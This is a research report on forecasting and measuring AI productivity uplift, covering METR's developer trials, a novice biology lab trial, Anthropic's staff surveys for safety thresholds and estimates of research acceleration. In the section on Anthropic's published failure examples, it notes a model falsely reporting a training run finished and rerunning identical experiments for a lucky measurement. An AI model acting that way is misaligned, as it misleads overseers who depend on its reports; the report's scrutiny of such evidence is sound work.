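| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The outside experts knew the trial's design, which projects were taking part and how many of the developers had used AI tools before. METR offered to pay them up to $50, or $100 in some cases, for an accurate answer. The incentive was weak because the payment fell with the square of the error, so an expert on the $50 rate who missed the ratio by 0.1 would have lost only 50 cents.

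Earlier research gave the experts some reason for optimism. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks that needed little knowledge of existing code. The experts may have assumed that these gains would carry over to people who already knew a large project in detail. If so, a bigger panel would not have helped. The two groups of experts had almost identical average forecasts, both wrong in the same direction.

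The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 when AI was forbidden and 0.64 when it was allowed. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it throughout the trial barely changed their minds. Experience does little to correct this mistake because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so can't compare the two times.

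AI may also make work feel faster by making it easier. Some developers, though not all, said working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which would be reasonable for someone who values ease as well as speed. But people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong even when they use it every day, and staff surveys at AI companies also rely on these impressions.

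### Objections to the result

It is unclear whether AI slowed the developers down because they were still learning the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer then thought to have more than 50 hours of experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the skill might take longer to acquire. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimate for the most experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

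The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. METR asked developers to split up anything that would take more than two hours, so the tasks were smaller than the developers' usual work, and the trial left out activities such as reviewing other people's code. The slowdown also seemed larger on the kinds of task developers knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings for people starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code.

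These points limit how widely the result applies, but several checks support the measurement for the tasks METR studied. On tasks with usable recordings, METR found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the times developers reported. Developers who had finished every task they committed to were still 21% slower with AI. Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour of forecast work, though that difference could be due to chance. However, developers who noticed themselves doing extra were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what would be expected if extra work explained the slowdown.

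The sample of sixteen developers is also small. METR's main confidence interval accounts for chance differences between tasks but not for which developers took part. When Becker and colleagues accounted for both, the interval became somewhat wider.

The models were among the best available at the time, so the trial was a fair test of forecasts made in early 2025. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% slowdown does not describe the tools of 2026. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that this is a general problem with AI trials, which can take two years or more. By the time the results appear, the model tested may no longer be available.

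### When people will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

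Neither result rules out zero effect. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that the trial underestimates the speedup, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

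Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. On eight of them, AI saves only half an hour, and on the other two it cuts the time to one hour:

time with AI = 8 × 9.5 + 2 × 1 = 78 hours, a saving of 22%

If the developer holds back the two tasks that AI is best at, the trial sees only the other eight:

time with AI = 8 × 9.5 = 76 hours instead of 80, a saving of 5%

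METR believes that a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. The bias could still be large, because two of the ten tasks in this example account for 18 of the 22 hours saved.

The tasks that developers did submit also had problems. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden, and developers who left agents running while they did other work found it hard to report their times.

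*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 6% across the whole trial. The estimate is 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they overestimate how much it helps. If so, the tasks they held back from the trial would probably have raised the average speed-up.

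A newer design lets every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5, and allowed each person eight hours of their own working time. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

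Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that AI was best at. METR also counted only the hours people spent actively working, which avoids some of the confusion about time spent waiting for agents. But the 1.8 is the gain over an older model, not over working without AI, and it comes from a single task. An organiser who asks a panel to forecast "the effect of AI" on research would now have to specify which of these comparisons they mean.

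### Novices in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much longer trial in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models would help beginners with laboratory skills related to making a virus, a possibility that worries biosecurity specialists. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but not language models, and the other half could use both.

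The main outcome was the number of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Of the 76 people with just the internet, 5 did so (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

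| | Success with internet only | Success with language models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But even the superforecasters overestimated how well the group with language models would do. If each of those 77 people had had a 16% chance of success, about 12 should have succeeded, and four or fewer would succeed in only about one in 280 trials.

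The ranking mostly reflects how hard the forecasters thought the work would be for beginners. The virologists' medians were far too high for both groups, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how difficult it was at first. They were much closer to the superforecasters on the effect of AI, with medians that differ by 10 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 8 for the superforecasters. In relative terms, the virologists predicted the smaller effect. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show which ratio was nearer the truth. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both.

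The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their forecasters, the order stayed the same in just over 75% of the samples. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. All 77 people forecast the same trial, so most of their errors could have a single explanation, that the work was harder or easier than they expected.

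The models may still have helped. People who had them did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

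The organisers made an even bigger forecasting error than the panel. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a better forecast, the organisers would have known to recruit more participants or give them more time.

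Over the eight weeks, participants who had language models came to think that the models helped less, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. METR's developers, by contrast, still believed at the end of their trial that AI had saved them time, possibly because a task that takes ten minutes too long is easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that it was useful partly because it settled a dispute about how well novices do without AI. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median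 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The same people then predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with language models would succeed, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. This range was narrow, given that one more success among the 77 people would have raised the first result by 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters may have anchored on that very uncertain result and allowed too little for how fast the models were improving.

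### Academics forecasting behavioural experiments

Two trials of AI tools are too few to show what kind of person forecasts trials well. Social scientists have more data, because they run many experiments and have started to collect forecasts of the results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to predict how people would perform at a task requiring effort under 15 conditions, some varying pay and others varying psychological motivation.

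The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging did not make the forecasts for METR's first trial accurate, because the average expert expected a large time saving. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, senior academics were no more accurate than junior ones, and accuracy did not depend on an academic's citations, field or experience with similar experiments. As a group, the academics predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions from best to worst.

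*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Expertise in the relevant field again made no difference to accuracy. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and some forecasters did consistently well across several studies. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is another reason not to weight a panel's answers by confidence.

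On average, these forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, as did the forecasters in METR's first trial and Active Site's. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also found that behavioural scientists overestimate how well interventions work, and that they predict no better than simple rules. Researchers may overestimate effects because they remember successful studies best, or because they give too little thought to what can go wrong between a good idea and a result.

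Forecasts that are too high can still be useful for choosing between options. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the average forecast predicted which effects would be larger. But individuals are not very reliable at this. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials of policies such as psychotherapy and training. Only 65% of the experts correctly identified the better of two policies, when guessing would have given 50%. If nine such experts voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 83% of the time, but shared errors would lower that figure.

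If forecasts are usually too high by a similar proportion, an organiser could scale them down. There is not yet enough evidence to do this for AI tools, and scaling cannot correct a forecast that has the wrong sign, such as a predicted 39% saving that turned out to be a 19% slowdown. By contrast, people mostly underestimated AI in the benchmark forecasts described earlier. Those forecasts were about what a model could do by itself, while the trials measured how much people gained from using one.

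Trials could also provide the closely matched seed questions that panels on new tools usually lack. The funder could ask the ten biologists to forecast the results of a trial of an earlier program, due in a few weeks. Comparing their forecasts with the results might reveal that all ten expect too much.

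## Surveys of AI companies' own researchers

Randomised trials take months, and AI companies usually have to make decisions about a new model sooner than that. Among other things, they need to know whether the model could take over much of the work of AI research, because progress might then move faster than their safety checks. Anthropic has increasingly relied on its own staff to judge this.

### How staff opinion became safety evidence

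Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Until early 2026 it included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to show that it had brought the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own down to an acceptable level.

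Anthropic checked for this ability with automated tests in which a model had to do tasks such as speeding up a piece of code or training a small language model. These tests are better at ruling the ability out than at confirming it. A model that fails at small research tasks can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes may still be unable to plan a month's work or notice that a project has gone wrong.

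By late 2025, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score of 0.604 on a set of small projects based on the work of Anthropic's researchers, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 technical staff, who spent over two hours trying the model on their own research. It thought a survey might be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tests.

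Anthropic's rule for this survey was to count the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the staff thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher and the median reported productivity gain was below threefold. None of the 18 staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median reported gain was twofold.

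For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, a survey of 16 staff became the main evidence for Anthropic's decision, this time without a rule set in advance. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), most of the automated tests no longer helped to rule anything out. In one test, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need 40 hours to make a piece of code run 300 times as fast, and the model, with an experimental setup, made it run 427 times as fast. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

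### Can the surveys show a trend?

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more productive AI makes them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, before the surveys about particular models began. The most recent figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners. Anthropic did not say how many people responded to that survey, but METR puts the number at 130.

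| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132, from across the company | 1.5 (average) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 2 (median), 3.2 (mean) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of teams | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 130, in a poll on the messaging service Slack | about 4 (geometric mean) |

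The figures are hard to compare, despite their apparent steep rise, because each survey covered a different group of people and Anthropic did not always report the same kind of average. The choice of average matters most in small surveys. The answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8, and leaving out a single answer of 8 would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2. Staff may well gain much more from Mythos Preview than from earlier models, but these surveys can't show how much more.

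It is also unclear what the respondents meant by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two readings of the fourfold figure. On the first, AI helps Anthropic as much as it would help to have its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. On the second, the tasks that staff now choose to do would take four times as long by hand. The second claim is weaker, because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick. Anthropic does not think that a fourfold gain on individual tasks makes research progress four times as fast.

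The August survey suggests how much these extra tasks might matter. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of the assisted work would not have happened without it. Together, these figures imply that about 16% of all their work was new. Suppose that an employee used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150, of which 16%, or 24 units, are new tasks such as optional dashboards. If a new task is worth half as much as an old one, the total value is

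126 + 24 ÷ 2 = 138

so the gain in value is 38%, not 50%.

Anthropic acknowledges METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. It suggests its own staff may do better because they have learned which tasks to give to Claude. This is only partly convincing, since the developers in METR's trial could also choose when to use AI, though Anthropic's staff have more freedom over which tasks they take on.

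Anthropic's records provide better support because they do not depend on engineers' impressions of their own speed. They show that engineers completed 67% more pull requests a day when the company adopted Claude Code. But this figure counts changes to code without measuring their value, and other things at the company may have changed at the same time.

### The sixteen answers

The survey on Opus 4.6 asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven of the 16 staff said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

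Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used this survey's result to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's external review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The accurate result was therefore 15 people who put the chance of the replacement below 50%, and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from its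 updated review, but recommends that readers use the original version.

METR's more serious objection is that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. Someone who estimated a 1% chance and someone who estimated a 45% chance would have ticked the same box, even though a 45% chance of crossing a safety threshold is not a low risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

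METR also doubts that staff can judge these matters accurately, because the developers in its own trial were so wrong. It is especially sceptical when people have spent little time with a model and have to imagine what it could do with better tools. Anthropic recognised a related trade-off when it chose the 16 respondents, since heavy users know the model best but may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It had surveyed mostly heavy users for Opus 4.5 and chose a broader group for Opus 4.6, which may have made the sample more representative but less well informed.

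METR considers the wording a minor problem. The survey's opening line told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. This reminder of the stakes could make people more careful, but it could also push them towards the answer they think the company wants. The heading above the key question seems worse, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which comes close to suggesting an answer.

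METR also rates the selective follow-up as a minor problem. It saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But even friendly conversations can correct mistakes in only one direction if the organisers speak only to people who gave one kind of answer. If two of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. Under the IDEA protocol, by contrast, everyone discusses their first answer and then answers again.

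Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, this time without following up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers. The fairest comparison is between people's first answers. At most 5 of 18 people (28%) saw replacement by Mythos Preview as possible, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was far more capable, so one would expect a clear increase. Staff may have raised their standards as the models improved, or the answers may depend more on who takes part than on the model.

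Anthropic has some evidence that first impressions are too generous. In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, which would tend to make staff look too optimistic.

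### What 0 of 16 can show

Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random from a large staff, and that a share p of the whole staff would have said the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The chance that nobody in the sample would say so is

(1 − p)¹⁶

If about 17% of the staff thought replacement was likely, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 5% of the time. Even a perfectly run survey with a result of 0 of 16 would therefore be compatible with up to one in six of the staff holding that view. Leaving out the missing answer gives 0 of 15 and raises this upper limit to 18%. If the missing person thought replacement was likely, the result would be 1 of 16 and the limit would be 26%.

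The first answers were very different from those after the follow-up. Five of 16 people initially answered "likely" or "already possible", which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59% for the whole staff. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the follow-up corrected misunderstandings or talked people out of their opinions.

Neither result measures what the model can do. If every employee thought there was a 30% chance of replacement, all of them would choose "unlikely" and the survey would report 0%, whether it covered 16 people or a thousand, even though everyone saw a substantial risk. The 31% in the first result is a share of people, not anyone's estimate of the chance of replacement.

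A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it would not remove errors that staff share because they use the same tools and hear about the same successes and failures.

The answers may also have differed because the respondents had different jobs. Anthropic asked people about replacement in their own area of work, and a model might be able to do an entry-level job in one team but not in another. Anthropic says it would expect a model that had crossed the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all areas. Testing for that would require several people from each area, and 16 people are too few.

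### Why METR still thought the risk was very low

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it did not think the Risk Report had shown this, and says it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR based its agreement mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. It found the unpublished material Anthropic shared, including examples of the model's mistakes, useful but not sufficient.

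METR found gaps in the argument as well as in the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so a model unable to automate AI research would presumably be unable to automate weapons research either. METR thinks this is probably right but wants to see the argument for it. It also points out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, which a survey about complete replacement would miss. For example, AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

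The public record that later reassured METR did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A smaller record could be expected for Mythos Preview, because the public could not use the model. Staff judgement therefore matters most for unreleased models, where outsiders have the least evidence to check it against.

### What Anthropic added later

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and the threshold is now the ability to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold. The most important reason was its staff's experience of using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer assessed that experience by talking to employees and observing their work. This method draws on more experience than a survey of 18 people, but it is harder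 for an outsider to examine.

To make that judgement easier to check, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the amount completed. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments at the end of a task, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. The examples are concrete, but Anthropic chose them, and they do not show how often such failures happen.

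Anthropic published a longer staff survey about Mythos Preview with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to completely replace an entry-level researcher. They thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks, and were almost evenly balanced about ambiguous ones. Questions about such tasks are more informative than questions about replacing a researcher, because staff have probably seen the model attempt the tasks but have never seen it hold a job.

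An assessment of one model can also affect decisions about later ones. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If the judgement about the stronger model was wrong, the error could carry over to the model compared with it.

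There is less to compare from other companies. When METR listed earlier surveys similar to its own, Anthropic was the only AI company whose staff surveys it included. Most of the public discussion therefore concerns one company's staff, though OpenAI and Google may also ask their researchers such questions.

### METR's larger survey

METR tried to ask better questions in its survey of 349 technical workers. The respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

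METR asked respondents about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The answers to these questions can be checked against one another. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that, without AI, they would have produced about half of its value that month. METR found that answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, but the medians for these two differed noticeably. It also expected the question about copies to produce larger numbers, because several people have to coordinate with one another, but the results did not clearly show this.

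METR gave respondents penalty points for contradictory or impossible answers, such as time allocations that added up to far more than 100%. About two thirds of the original 359 respondents had at least one such problem, but METR removed only 10. It considers the answers broadly consistent.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's help by similar amounts beforehand and afterwards. In the survey, the median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this matches what the developers in its trial believed at the time. It differs from what METR measured in the trial, though the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work.

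METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two more and lacked enough information to judge another two. The last person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the agents had increased the quantity of this person's work more than its value.

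METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know how badly people overestimated AI's help in the 2025 trial. Alternatively, they may be giving that one trial too much weight, or doing work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't test it with this survey.

### Whom to ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or people who research productivity, how much more valuable AI has made employees' work. Managers decide how much to spend on AI tools and see what a whole team produces. They may notice that a project took two months when similar ones used to take four. The feeling that AI makes work easier is also less likely to mislead them.

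But a manager can't see what the team would have done without AI either. Managers learn about productivity partly from their teams, so they may pick up the same exaggerated impressions. Nobody has yet shown that managers give more accurate answers, and the panels described earlier offer little reason to assume that seniority helps.

Restricting a survey to people who have studied the question raises a different problem, because they will all have read the same few good studies. If METR's staff, for example, have drawn too strong a lesson from the 2025 trial, a panel of only people like them would agree closely and still be wrong. The company would also have to decide who counts as having studied the question, and its choice could largely determine the answer. It would be safer to ask managers, productivity researchers and ordinary staff, and report the three sets of answers separately.

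Some changes would improve these surveys regardless of who takes part. METR wants to question the same people repeatedly, which would show whether their gains match their predictions and make successive surveys easier to compare. It also suggests using the same survey at several AI companies. For the question about replacement, a company could ask staff how likely a model is to complete each of 20 named week-long projects, then have the model try them. The results would show both what the model can do and which staff judge it well.

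The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. It suggests that a future survey might actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a known probability, so that people have a reason to think harder about what the tools are worth to them. If the company chose who lost access purely at random, it could also compare the two groups' work, which would make part of the survey a randomised trial.

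## From reported uplift to the pace of research

Even if Anthropic's staff were right in April 2026 that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, the company's models would not have improved four times as fast. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, and models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which depends more on chips and money than on researchers' time. Anyone converting reported uplift into a pace of research has to judge how much each of these factors matters.

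### Greenblatt's model

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a simple way to convert reported uplift into the pace of research. The first input, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. A fourfold acceleration helps much more than a staff four times as large, because extra people have to coordinate.

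The second input is the computing power available for experiments. Both inputs equal 1 before AI starts to help:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If labour goes four times as fast and compute stays the same, the pace is

4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.14

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

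2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 1.76

which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Overall pace if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double the overall pace |
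|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Two people who accepted the fourfold figure could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace or increased it by only a third.

Anthropic's own conversion was far more conservative. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 times. In Greenblatt's model, staff working 40 times as fast would make progress more than five times as fast. For Anthropic's estimate to hold, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25. In another model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the required acceleration is about 8 times. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have meant only that the uplift reported in its survey would have to reach 40 times, without tying those reports to an exact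 definition of uplift. That reading would be defensible, but it would also make the fourfold figure a poor guide to the pace of research.

The shape of the formula matters too. Under Greenblatt's version, faster staff always help. If people's work and experiments instead have to take turns, as in the earlier example of a project that spends half its time waiting, the formula becomes

pace of algorithmic progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

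Fourfold labour then gives 1.7, and infinitely fast staff would give only 2.2. The overall pace could not exceed about 1.8 without more computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thinks the first formula is closer to the truth for accelerations below about thirtyfold, but the data on how well labour can replace experiments are inconclusive.

Greenblatt also doubted the fourfold figure itself. Greenblatt's best guess for the labour acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, which in the model makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

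Other inputs, such as code output, need similar treatment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as before. METR (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as good as the old. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If only half of the output counts, the researcher uplift is 2 and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast.

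### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Observers can avoid these conversions by measuring progress directly, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) aimed to do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

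The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also moved to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to how much the benchmarks can show.

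The estimate is also a ratio, so it depends on the old rate as much as the new one. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If the earlier scores were misleading and the old rate was actually 13 points, the acceleration is only about 1.5. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for all developers is a poor guide to Anthropic.

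Factors other than AI's help with research can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was two to three times as steep as for other models. METR's baseline period may include both kinds, so the switch to reasoning models could explain part of the change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for that model, or tuned it to internal benchmarks.

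METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. These models also make it less likely that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

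### What METR's team judged

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models "around twice" as fast on well-specified tasks. This estimate is close to the benchmark result but is a separate judgement that also draws on confidential evidence. Most of the team agreed with it. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The team also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This figure is much further from anything METR could measure, because nobody can observe Anthropic over the same months without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

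The interviews make it plausible that AI contributed a lot, but an interviewee who sees more experiments running cannot easily tell how many of them led to a better model. AI was also not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

The judgement is more persuasive because it went against expectations instead of confirming the team's own forecast. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But this is still one small team whose members saw the same documents and talked to the same people, so their errors are probably correlated.

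### The redacted evidence

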